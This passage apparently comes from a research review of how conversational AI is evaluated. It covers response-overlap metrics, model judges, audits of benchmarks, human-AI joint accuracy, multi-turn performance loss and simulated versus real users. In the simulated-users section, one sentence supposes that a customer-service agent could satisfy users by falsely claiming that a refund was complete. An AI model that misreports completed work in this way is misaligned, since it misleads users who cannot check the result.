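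Zhang and Traum retrained both systems on complete conversations. The baseline now scored higher than LAPDOG on BLEU (8.03 to 6.56 out of 100) and on another overlap metric, while LAPDOG was still slightly ahead on a third. Two people and two language models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, then rated replies to 20 test conversations from 1 to 5, with the source of each reply hidden. The baseline averaged 2.71, LAPDOG 2.43 and the original human replies about 4. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant, so the stories may not have made the replies worse, but there is no longer evidence that they made them better.

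The study also compared the raters with each other. The two people's ratings correlated at 0.44, while correlations between a person's ratings and a model's averaged between 0.29 and 0.54, depending on the pair. The models therefore seem to have agreed with people about as well as the people agreed with each other. Correlations between any rater and an overlap metric averaged between −0.01 and 0.19. Zhang and Traum describe the agreement between people and models as very high, but "moderate" would be more accurate. Twenty conversations are too few to show that people and models are interchangeable as raters, and one of the two people was Traum. The raters were scoring "overall response quality", which need not include whether the speakers understood each other.

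### Larger tests of model judges

A much larger test gave less encouraging results. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, paid professional writers to compose hundreds of conversations on topics such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. Language models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 wrote alternative versions of the turns. Five annotators compared each alternative with the writer's turn for content and style, and judged whether it was a reasonable way to continue the conversation. The benchmark, UPHELD, has labels for more than 30,000 alternatives.

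The table shows how well several automatic scores correlate with the annotators' labels. Embedding similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning. The combined score comes from a random forest, a statistical model that the researchers trained on UPHELD's labels using all the other scores.

| Automatic score | Content | Style | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
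| Model judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Combined score | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The results of Subasic and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that language models are weak judges of longer conversations. The content and style labels measure how closely a turn resembles what one writer wrote, so a measure of similarity has an advantage in predicting them. Reasonableness is closer to quality, but annotators found most turns from every language model reasonable, so there was little variation for any score to predict. The combined score did well on UPHELD, but its correlation with content labels fell to 0.23 and 0.32 on conversations from two other sources.

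The five annotators also often disagreed with each other, and all gave the same label in only about a quarter of cases. When all five agreed, the yes-or-no judge matched them 93 per cent of the time. When only two chose the most common label, the judge matched that label about 76 per cent of the time. Some of the judges' apparent errors are therefore in cases where people also disagree.

Clarifying questions can lose marks when annotators compare turns with a reference, as one of UPHELD's examples shows. A customer is deciding what vehicle to buy. The writer's next turn, used as the reference, suggests test-driving a Ford pickup, while the model's turn asks what the truck is for, how many people it must seat and what the budget is. An annotator gave the model's turn the lowest mark for content, style and reasonableness. The turn asked six questions at once, and the instructions allowed a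 low mark for wordiness. But even a single well-chosen question would have lost marks for content, because the writer's turn didn't ask it.

Subasic and colleagues argue that their conversations are practical enough to have a more or less correct next turn. To check this, they had GPT-4o write two continuations of the same conversation and then judge whether their content was similar. It judged them similar in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for open-ended questions. This shows that one model tends to make the same choice twice, but a different speaker might still reasonably ask a question first.

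In UPHELD and the LAPDOG study, the human raters read conversations between other people. The evaluation track of the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), a research competition, used ratings from the chatbots' users instead. In *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), students talked to chatbots for about 15 turns on topics such as finding an apartment. They then answered ten survey questions, including how trustworthy the chatbot seemed and how good the conversation was overall. Competitors had to predict the answers from the transcripts, using open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

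The best average rank correlation on the 120 test conversations was 0.17, from the organisers' own baseline, which simply prompted Llama-3-8B for marks. The baseline's correlation was 0.38 for the overall rating but −0.11 for trust. The average used absolute values, in case some competitors had reversed a scale. With the minus signs restored, the baseline's average would have been 0.12. All the automatic methods also favoured the chatbot from the French company Mistral, which the students ranked much lower.

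Llama-3-8B was small even for 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best judges can do now. A larger model would not fix the baseline's other weakness, a prompt that told the judge to focus only on the chatbot's replies and not on the user's messages. A judge that followed this instruction would disregard a user's correction such as "No, that's not what I meant", which is about the best evidence of misunderstanding a transcript can contain.

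### The overhearer argument

A 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark gives reason to expect people outside a conversation to miss things. One person told another how to arrange a set of unusual figures while a third listened and tried to follow the same instructions. The overhearers heard every word but arranged the figures less accurately than the people being addressed.

Clark's theory of conversation predicts this result, and Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) count it among the findings that confirm the theory. Speakers add detail until their listener understands, whether or not an overhearer does. Fox Tree and Clark (2013), in *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback*, likewise link better understanding to being able to respond while the speaker is still talking. *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, by Clark and Krych, reports an experiment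 in which people directed others in building Lego models, and builders who worked from taped instructions made many more errors.

A judge reading a transcript likewise cannot ask what a speaker meant, and the speakers chose their words for each other. The judge may therefore mark down a phrase that both speakers understood. People's short descriptions in the PhotoBook game probably got low CLIPScores for much the same reason. A judge may also rate an explanation highly because it seems clear, even though it confused the user who received it.

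In other ways, a judge is better placed than Schober and Clark's overhearers, who had to keep up with the speech. A judge can reread the transcript and look ahead. If a user says at the twentieth turn that she meant Thursday all along, the judge can go back and find the turn where the system took her to mean Tuesday. An evaluator can also give the judge information that the participants lacked, such as the user's written goal or both players' photographs. With it, the judge might discover a disagreement that neither participant has noticed.

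Schober and Clark also asked their overhearers to follow the instructions, whereas an evaluator wants to know whether the *addressee* followed them. An overhearer who cannot follow a description can still notice that the addressee hesitated, asked twice and then picked up the right figure. Participants' own reports are not always reliable either. The user who got a hotel with parking by luck would probably report that the system had understood her.

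Evaluators therefore have good reason not to treat the judge's comprehension as a substitute for the user's. The argument applies most strongly when the judge scores a single reply without access to the user's response. The DSTC12 results are consistent with the argument but support it only weakly, since the judges were small models and the questions differed. For curiosity, for example, the students rated how much the chatbot had tried to get to know them, while the baseline was prompted to judge whether the chatbot explored the topic. A better test would ask the user, a human reader and a strong model the same questions about the same conversations.

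### An audit of 16 benchmarks

The weaknesses of reply scores would matter less if evaluators scored more than the quality of replies. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, examined what 16 well-known benchmarks measure. They use "alignment" to mean how well an AI system serves its users, but most of their eight dimensions concern the interaction between user and system.

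Two trained coders who did not write the paper read each benchmark's documentation. They scored each dimension 0 if the benchmark did not cover it, 1 if it covered it partly or incidentally, and 2 if it explicitly measured it. They had to support every score above 0 with a quotation. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87. In the main group of 11 benchmarks, it was only 0.58 for the handling of vague requests, where they often struggled to decide whether a benchmark measured clarification. Borderline cases usually received the lower score.

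| Dimension | Benchmarks that measure it explicitly | Number that cover it partly |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying vague requests | Rifts | 5 |
| User control over how the system works | None | 1 |
| Helping the user check the answer | None | 0 |
| Keeping track across turns | MT-Bench, CURATe, τ-bench, Common Ground | 3 |
| Grounding | Rifts, Common Ground | 4 |
| Who does the work of repair | Common Ground | 1 |
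| Adapting to the individual user | CURATe | 1 |
| Realistic workflow and oversight | τ-bench | 10 |

No benchmark received any credit for testing whether the system helps users check its answers, for instance by stating its assumptions or how sure it is. Only τ-bench received credit for user control, and that was partial. Vishwarupe and colleagues class four benchmarks as interactional: τ-bench, CURATe (which tests whether a system remembers safety-critical facts about a user), Rifts (which tests whether it asks for clarification when it should) and Common Ground, the puzzle benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues. Three of these measure keeping track across turns and two measure grounding, so Vishwarupe and colleagues overstate somewhat when they describe the four as covering largely separate dimensions. But only one of the 16 benchmarks explicitly measures who does the work of repair, and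 none of the four fully covers more than three dimensions.

The audit also shows that using data from real users is not enough to make a benchmark test interaction. Chatbot Arena, where people talk to two models and vote for the one they prefer, received partial credit on four dimensions. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but scores isolated answers, and it received credit on only one of those four.

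Because the coding was strict, a benchmark may include measures related to a feature that was coded "absent". One coder wanted to give HELM, a broad suite of tests, partial credit for helping users check answers because it includes measures of explanation. The final score was 0, on the grounds that those measures serve researchers rather than users. The sample consists mainly of prominent benchmarks for language models and omits specialised dialogue studies such as the PhotoBook experiment. It therefore shows what developers commonly report, which is less than researchers know how to measure.

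### Identical models in different deployments

Vishwarupe and colleagues combine the audit with a more general argument. They write the behaviour of a system in use as

B = f(M, S, C)

where *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around it (its instructions, memory, tools and interface) and *C* is the setting, including who uses it and who supervises it. Imagine two clinics that use the same model. Clinic A passes each question straight to it. Clinic B's software makes it ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Asked whether two drugs interact, A's system answers and B's asks a question. A test of the model alone must give both clinics the same score, because *M* is the same, so the test cannot show which clinic's system checks what it needs to know.

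The argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest, because a test that cannot distinguish these two clinics may still help predict how either will behave. If models that ask good questions under one set of instructions tend to do so under others, a model's score is useful evidence about most deployments. How useful depends on how much *S* and *C* change the behaviour, which only experiments can determine.

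Vishwarupe and colleagues put 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders scored the transcripts from 0 to 2 without knowing which instructions the model had received. One set of instructions told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check its answer. On questions that left out important details, these instructions raised Claude's average score for helping the user check the answer from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33, and Llama's fell from 1.25 to 0.50.

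So the effect of the instructions varied by model, enough to change how the models ranked. However, each average comes from only 12 transcripts, and no real users took part. GPT-4o's result is also puzzling, because the paper illustrates the same instructions with a GPT-4o answer that contains the kind of help described in them. That answer was not part of the blind test, but it suggests that the model can follow the instructions.

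The argument is also about which system an evaluator tests, as distinct from how the evaluator scores it. An evaluator could test the complete systems of both clinics on single replies, and the difference would show at once. The scoring rule would then decide which clinic came out ahead. BLEU would probably favour Clinic A if the reference were a direct answer, while a rule that rewarded necessary questions would favour Clinic B. A test with long conversations would still not show how a model behaves under instructions that the evaluator never tried. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this consequence and ask researchers to state the model, the surrounding software and the setting to which each result applies.

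### What response scores are good for

Response scores remain popular for good reasons. BLEU costs almost nothing to compute and always gives the same reply the same score, so a developer can compare two versions of a system overnight and another laboratory can check the result. Model judges cost more and their scores can vary between runs, but they are far cheaper than recruiting students for 15-turn conversations every time the system changes.

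Scoring single replies also allows a controlled comparison. Every system receives the same preceding conversation, so a difference in scores must come from the replies or the scoring. In live conversations, one system may do better because it happened to get more patient users. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that comparisons between laboratories matter but think researchers too often put comparability ahead of validity.

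Moreover, some faults, such as insults and invented facts, are in the reply itself, however the user interprets it. One of LAPDOG's characters says that he works as an electrician in Texas and then adds, "I'm a recluse and I build robots." A reader doesn't need to know what the other person is thinking to see that this doesn't follow.

A test of single replies can cover part of grounding if the evaluator picks a point where the request is ambiguous and gives credit for asking about it, roughly as Rifts does. In such a test, "Did you want the hotel with parking?" would get full marks instead of 0. But the test would stop before the user answered, so it could not show whether she understood the question or whether the system then booked the hotel she meant.

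## Why good answers do not guarantee good results with users

A test that scores only the system's reply misses what the user does with it. Some researchers therefore let people finish the conversation and then score the answer or decision they reached. To interpret that joint score, they need to know how well the model does on the same tasks alone and how well people do without it. The model's score shows whether it had the knowledge the tasks required, and comparing the joint score with the people's unaided score shows whether the model helped them.

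### Medical decisions by the public

A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a study of this kind by Bean and colleagues (2026). In it, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. They had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a suitable next step, such as staying at home or going to hospital. Some used one of three language models, and the rest were a control group.

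Bean and colleagues found that models performed strongly on invented medical scenarios on their own, but people who used the models were no better than the control group at choosing the next step and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. People and models exchanged incomplete information, and people had difficulty using the models' suggestions. People with real symptoms might describe them differently than the participants described the invented ones.

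Even users with medical knowledge may not benefit from a model's help. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The model did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. In interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), members of the public said they relied on such tools to gather and analyse information, but combined the information and made the final decision themselves. A test of the model alone does not measure how well users carry out those last two steps.

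### ChatBench

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made the comparison on a larger set of 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Paid online workers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, earning a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. Some workers tried each question themselves before opening the chat, while others went straight to it. Each model also answered every question 50 times without a user.

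The test format affects how closely the score of a model tested alone matches the accuracy of people using it. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter, and scores from this format differed from users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer freely and then extracted its choice, the average difference fell to 10 points.

Even the better solo test overstated the gap between the models. When tested alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama, but among people who went straight to a model, those using GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate. Among people who first tried the question themselves, the gap was 5 points. A model's solo accuracy was also a poor guide to which questions people would get right with its help. The correlation was about 0.45, and it would have been around 0.9 if people had reproduced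 the model's solo performance.

The chats still helped people more often than they hurt. After chatting, workers who had first answered alone corrected 54 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned 10 per cent of their right ones.

Only 34 per cent of the conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the user entering more or less the original question, the model answering it, and the user submitting that answer. One question asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 is *not* 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. If a user types only, "How do I round to the nearest hundred?", the model can explain rounding perfectly, but the user still has to work out that the answer is 559.

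### Where the failure happened

A joint score cannot show which step failed. Let *q* be the share of conversations in which the model states the right answer. Let *a* be the chance that the user submits the right answer when the model has stated it, and *b* the chance when it has not. The joint success rate is

*J* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Suppose one system states the right answer in 90 per cent of conversations, but users adopt it in only 60 per cent of those. Another states it in half of its conversations, and users always adopt it. If users of both systems find the answer themselves in 10 per cent of the conversations where the system doesn't state it, both systems have a success rate of 55 per cent. The first might benefit from clearer explanations and the second from asking users about missing details.

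Chang and colleagues selected conversations where the user submitted a wrong answer to a question that the model had always answered correctly on its own. There were over 300 such conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama. The researchers had GPT-4o label the transcripts.

| What the model told the user | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
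| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In most of these failures, the user never saw the right answer. The user's first substantive message usually did not copy the question closely, and it often left out essential information, such as a number needed for a calculation.

That places the problem in the exchange of information but does not show who should have prevented it. The user omitted the number, and the model did not ask for it. Since Clark and Brennan treat understanding as joint work, either partner could have corrected the omission. The labels also describe conversations after the fact. Users who reworded a question may have been those who found it hardest, and they might have done badly even if they had copied it in full. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to change only one step, for instance by secretly giving the model the complete question.

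A user working with a model can also do better than the model alone. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model almost always got wrong by itself but a user answered correctly with its help. In nearly half of those conversations, the model gave the right answer, which suggests that the user's prompting helped it.

People answering the mathematics questions with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. This pattern is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that people and AI together scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) below whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat the better of the two when people were stronger than the AI, but fell short of it when the AI was stronger.

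Most of the AI systems in that analysis were not generative. The same three researchers have since built an automated version that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), human-AI combinations scored 0.53 above people alone but 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, with only small human checks. The 0.35 figure also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone.

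### One request, split across several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of how information reaches a model by keeping the information itself the same. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The researchers split the problem into five pieces, called shards. A simulated user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready, then reveals at most one more shard per turn. If the shard about melting comes last, a model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours, and must then notice that its answer no longer holds.

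Each request appears in three main forms. FULL is the original, in one message. SHARDED is the conversation. CONCAT puts all the shards into one message as a list, so the model gets the new wording without the turns. The total loss therefore has two parts:

FULL − SHARDED = (FULL − CONCAT) + (CONCAT − SHARDED)

The first part is the cost of rewording the request, and the second is the cost of delivering it over several turns.

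Laban and colleagues ran 600 requests in each form, ten times per model, on 15 models that included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks ranged from writing code to summarising documents. On average, models kept 95 per cent of their FULL score in CONCAT but lost 39 per cent of it in SHARDED, so rewording explained little of the loss. Scores fell in SHARDED even though models could make several attempts, with the conversation ending as soon as one was correct. Laban and colleagues observed models answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and then relying too much on their own earlier answers.

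They also tried repeating the user's information, with these average scores on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers:

| Form | What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| CONCAT | All shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| SHARDED | At most one new shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| SNOWBALL | Each turn repeats all earlier shards | 61.8 | 65.3 |
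| RECAP | SHARDED, then one message with every shard | 66.5 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in RECAP than in CONCAT, even though the last message in RECAP contains everything that CONCAT does. The earlier messages must still have been hurting its performance.

Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to unreliability rather than lower ability. They define a model's aptitude on a request as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. But these definitions make such a result likely on tasks scored as right or wrong. If a model goes from ten successes in ten runs to six, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The finding shows that models could often still solve the split request,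 but it does not show that their ability was almost intact.

The researchers think they probably underestimated the loss with real people, because their simulated user always supplies all the information in the end and never goes off topic. ChatBench supports the first point, since its users often left information out. However, a person who read "three hours" might immediately object that snowballs melt. The simulated user only chose the next shard and phrased it naturally, so the models got less repair than a human partner would provide.

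### Results with newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the split-request test with newer models. All five models tested scored lower in SHARDED than in FULL. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5 and 0.19 for the older GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B are also newer than GPT-4o, but their scores dropped slightly more, by 0.21 and 0.22. Grok had the highest FULL score but not the smallest drop.

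Li and colleagues then tested whether a model's own earlier replies lower its score. They replayed the conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Replacements padded to the length of the original replies worked as well as short ones, so the benefit did not come merely from shortening the conversation.

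The small average effect combines large gains and large losses. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.22 on tasks that involve calling other software and lowered them by 0.13 on coding. Among tasks scored as right or wrong, removing them turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since repeated runs of the same edit did not always give the same result. Deleting all of a model's earlier replies can evidently remove useful work as well as bad guesses.

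Rewording can reduce performance more than Laban and colleagues found. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the three forms to systems that search for documents before answering. Some systems performed much worse on CONCAT than on FULL, especially those whose search depends directly on the wording of the query. Others found the right evidence over several turns, but the language model failed to combine it into a correct answer. An evaluator who compared only FULL with SHARDED would have blamed the conversation for both failures.

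A simple fall in scores from turn to turn is harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses series of questions from real patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. But the second question might be harder to answer even on its own.

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by giving a model the same question twice, once alone and once after a conversation on related topics. GPT-4.1 then judges which reply is better. If the conversation makes no difference, the reply after it should win about half the time. That reply won 40.2 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, but 53.2 per cent for the small open model Qwen 3 8B.

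Every question in TurnWise makes sense without the earlier turns, so a model can do well without combining information from different messages. The benchmark therefore measures how a preceding conversation affects the quality of a reply, while the split-request test measures whether a model can assemble a request that arrives in pieces. An older version of GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies for every model, which may have led stronger models to imitate it. The comparison of a model with itself also doesn't adjust for length, so a reply that is brief because the conversation has already covered part of the answer could lose to a longer one written without that conversation.

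### Can simulated users replace people?

The split-request tests used simulated users, as do many tests of AI agents. Simulated users are cheap, can be run repeatedly, and are consistent enough to test every system on the same tasks. However, the results may not apply to people.

The best evidence for simulated users comes from Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which people used nine language models for help with mathematics or writing, then had GPT-4o play the users. When they gave GPT-4o a profile of each person, with details such as knowledge and writing style, the ratings from the simulated conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.77 for mathematics and 0.70 for writing. Without profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. The simulations cost less than 3 per cent as much as the human study.

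However, Dou and colleagues drew each profile from the real conversation the simulation was meant to match, and a developer testing a new system would have no such conversation. The correlations also compare averages for groups of conversations, such as those with one model on problems of one difficulty. They show that simulations can rank those groups roughly correctly, but not that simulations can predict how well people will do.

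ChatBench tested prediction on new questions. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user on questions they had held back, before and after training it on the real conversations. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy on individual questions correlated with that of real users:

| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
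| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Testing with the untrained simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than testing the model alone. The simulated user made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do, so it did not predict the failures the study had found. Training it helped considerably, though for Llama the trained version was only slightly better than testing the model alone.

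Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the 165 customer-service tasks of τ-bench. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. It did better with most of the general-purpose models acting as users than with people. These models tended to give full details at once, where a person might begin with only a name and a vague request, and they were more polite and less likely to complain when something went wrong. If a simulated user gives an order number unprompted, the test cannot show whether the agent would have asked for it.

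Four models specially trained to imitate users made the agent look worse than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions. Prompting did not easily fix the problem either. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to act more like the people they had observed, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell.

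An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 τ-bench shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded with a simulated user. They then had people in four countries do the tasks with the same agent. They measured the mismatch as

*E* = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

where *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the success rates with human and simulated users at level *i*, and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the human conversations. For participants in the United States, *E* was 15.1 percentage points. Yet their average success rate was 45.2 per cent, less than 5 points below the simulated average of 50. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people. On tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded with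 only 39.0 per cent of people.

The first gap is probably overstated. Seshadri and colleagues picked the hardest tasks because the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, and some of those failures may have been bad luck that would not recur in another five attempts. Bad luck cannot explain the gap in the other direction. The agent also succeeded more often with American speakers of standard English (50.6 per cent) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent), but testing with a single simulated user gives one figure for both groups.

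Simulations may be particularly unsuitable for studying repair, because repair happens only after something goes wrong. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 continue real meetings and debates. With ordinary prompts, the models produced far fewer interruptions, misunderstandings and similar problems than the human speakers. When prompted to match human rates, they produced too many. The evidence is firmer for interruptions than for misunderstandings, because the five people who checked the labels showed almost no agreement on how many misunderstandings a conversation contained. Meetings also differ from chats between a user and an assistant.

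Real users can misjudge whether a task succeeded. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it had marked as passed. The check is sometimes too strict, for instance when a problem has another valid solution. But the users could not inspect the database, so an agent could have satisfied them by wrongly saying that a refund was complete.

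Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents with both simulated users and people. Developers can use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The developers can then report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated users.

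## Tasks that can only be solved by sharing information

Evaluators worried about lucky successes can keep scoring outcomes if they choose a task that two partners can hardly ever complete without understanding each other. The chance of succeeding by luck, *g*, is then close to zero. On this view, researchers need better outcome measures and don't have to examine the conversation itself.

Designers of such tasks usually give each partner information that the other lacks. Eisenstein and colleagues liken their tests to the "information gap" exercises that language teachers used in the 1980s, in which learners had to tell each other what they knew to finish a job together.

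### Agreement games

Schlangen (2019), in *Grounded Agreement Games*, objected to how researchers collected conversations about pictures, in which one crowd worker asked questions about a picture and another answered them. The pictures were so easy to describe that the workers never had to deal with a misunderstanding, so a system trained on their conversations could not learn to repair one. The worker answering also had no goal that depended on what the questioner did with the answers.

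In an agreement game, two players receive a question and the information they need to answer it, which may be split between them. They exchange messages freely, and the game ends only when one player proposes an answer and the other explicitly accepts it. The players have to find the answer and agree on whether they have found it. In Clark and Brennan's terms, requiring explicit acceptance raises the criterion for how well the players need to understand each other.

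In Schlangen's main example, MeetUp, two players move separately through photographs of rooms and try to meet in a room of a given type, but neither can see where the other is. In one game, the room was a utility room. One player found a washer and dryer and thought she had arrived. Her partner described a pet bowl under a window, but she could not see one, so they kept looking. She then asked whether a utility room was like a laundry room, and her partner looked up the definition. They had to settle what the term meant because neither could end the game alone.

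This rule also helps an evaluator interpret failures. If both MeetUp players signal that they have met but are in different rooms, the failure shows that each has a false belief about where the other is. An ordinary success rate would combine such games with those in which the players ran out of time. Failure is weaker evidence of misunderstanding in another of Schlangen's games, where players agree on what distinguishes two groups of birds, because they can understand each other perfectly and still be wrong about the birds.

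### Finding the same dot

*A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2019) introduced OneCommon, a task in which players are unlikely to succeed by luck. Each player sees seven dots of various sizes and shades of grey. Four, five or six of the dots appear in both views, but neither player knows which. After chatting, each player selects one dot, and they succeed only if they select the same one. If both chose at random, they would succeed in about 8 per cent of games with four shared dots and 12 per cent of games with six.

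The players also have no exact names for what they see. They often said "black" for the darkest dot in view, even when it was dark grey, and a partner who saw a darker dot could easily pick the wrong one. Words such as "slightly" and "almost" were far more common than in a similar game about people's names and employers.

In 6,760 conversations, pairs of crowd workers succeeded 66 per cent of the time when they shared four dots, 77 per cent with five and 87 per cent with six. These figures are useful for interpreting a system's score, since even people who were trying to understand each other failed about a third of the time when they shared only four dots.

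Players can also coordinate without talking, because some dots stand out. Udagawa and Aizawa trained a program to predict a player's choice from that player's dots alone. The program was right about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent by chance, because people preferred dots with extreme shades or sizes. An evaluator could measure how much this helps by comparing the success rates of pairs who talk and pairs who don't.

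### Dividing the same words over more turns

Sharing information doesn't always require a conversation, because one good message may be enough. Eisenstein and colleagues designed MT-PingEval to test whether models benefit from going back and forth. Suppose Alice has private information X₁ and must give the answer, while Bob has private information X₂. Each message can contain at most *n* tokens (words or parts of words) and can depend on the writer's own information and the conversation so far. A game is level-*k* interactive if some way of writing the messages brings Alice's expected score above a chosen threshold *c* after *k* turns.

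- At level 0, Alice can answer alone: E[score(X₁)] > *c*.
- At level 1, one message from Bob is enough: E[score(X₁, m₂)] > *c*, where m₂ = f₂(X₂). For example, Bob has a picture and Alice must name the main object in it.
- At level 2, Alice writes first and Bob's message can depend on hers: E[score(X₁, m₁, m₂)] > *c*, where m₁ = f₁(X₁) and m₂ = f₂(X₂, m₁). For example, each has a picture, and only Alice knows that she must say whether hers contains more beads. Bob cannot describe everything in a short message, but if she asks, "How many beads?", he can answer in a word.

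A game that players can solve in *k* turns is also solvable in *k* + 1, so the useful games are those that need at least two turns. Limiting message length is essential, because otherwise Bob could describe his whole picture in one message. A strong model may also convey in one message what a weaker model needs several to convey, so a game's level depends partly on who is playing. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore use the levels to guide game design and do not calculate them.

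In the main test, each player has 128 tokens, and the researchers vary the number of turns from 2 to 16. Each player can write one message of up to 128 tokens with two turns, or eight messages of up to 16 tokens with 16 turns. The players can achieve anything in 16 turns that they can achieve in two. For example, Bob can split his best 128-token description into eight pieces, and Alice can reply "go on" until she has them all. The best possible score therefore never falls as the number of turns increases, and it should rise if Alice can use her turns to ask for what she needs.

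This guarantee applies to the best possible play. A model that is bad at splitting up a message may do worse with 16 turns even if it understands its partner just as well. We can't tell from a falling score why the model used its turns poorly.

Eisenstein and colleagues had copies of each model play 1,000 examples of each of five games. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen-VL8B, Gemma3-12B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. They tested the Gemini models with and without private reasoning before each message.

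| Game | What the players must do | Scores as turns increased from 2 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Each sees one position from the same game; decide which came first | Rose somewhat for Gemini without reasoning; GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma stayed near chance |
| COVR | Each sees one picture; answer a question about both | Mostly flat |
| MD3 | One describes a photograph; the other looks for it among six | Fell for every model |
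| Tangram | The same with four abstract shapes | Fell for every model |
| Name-game | Each has a list of people; find the one on both lists | Rose substantially |

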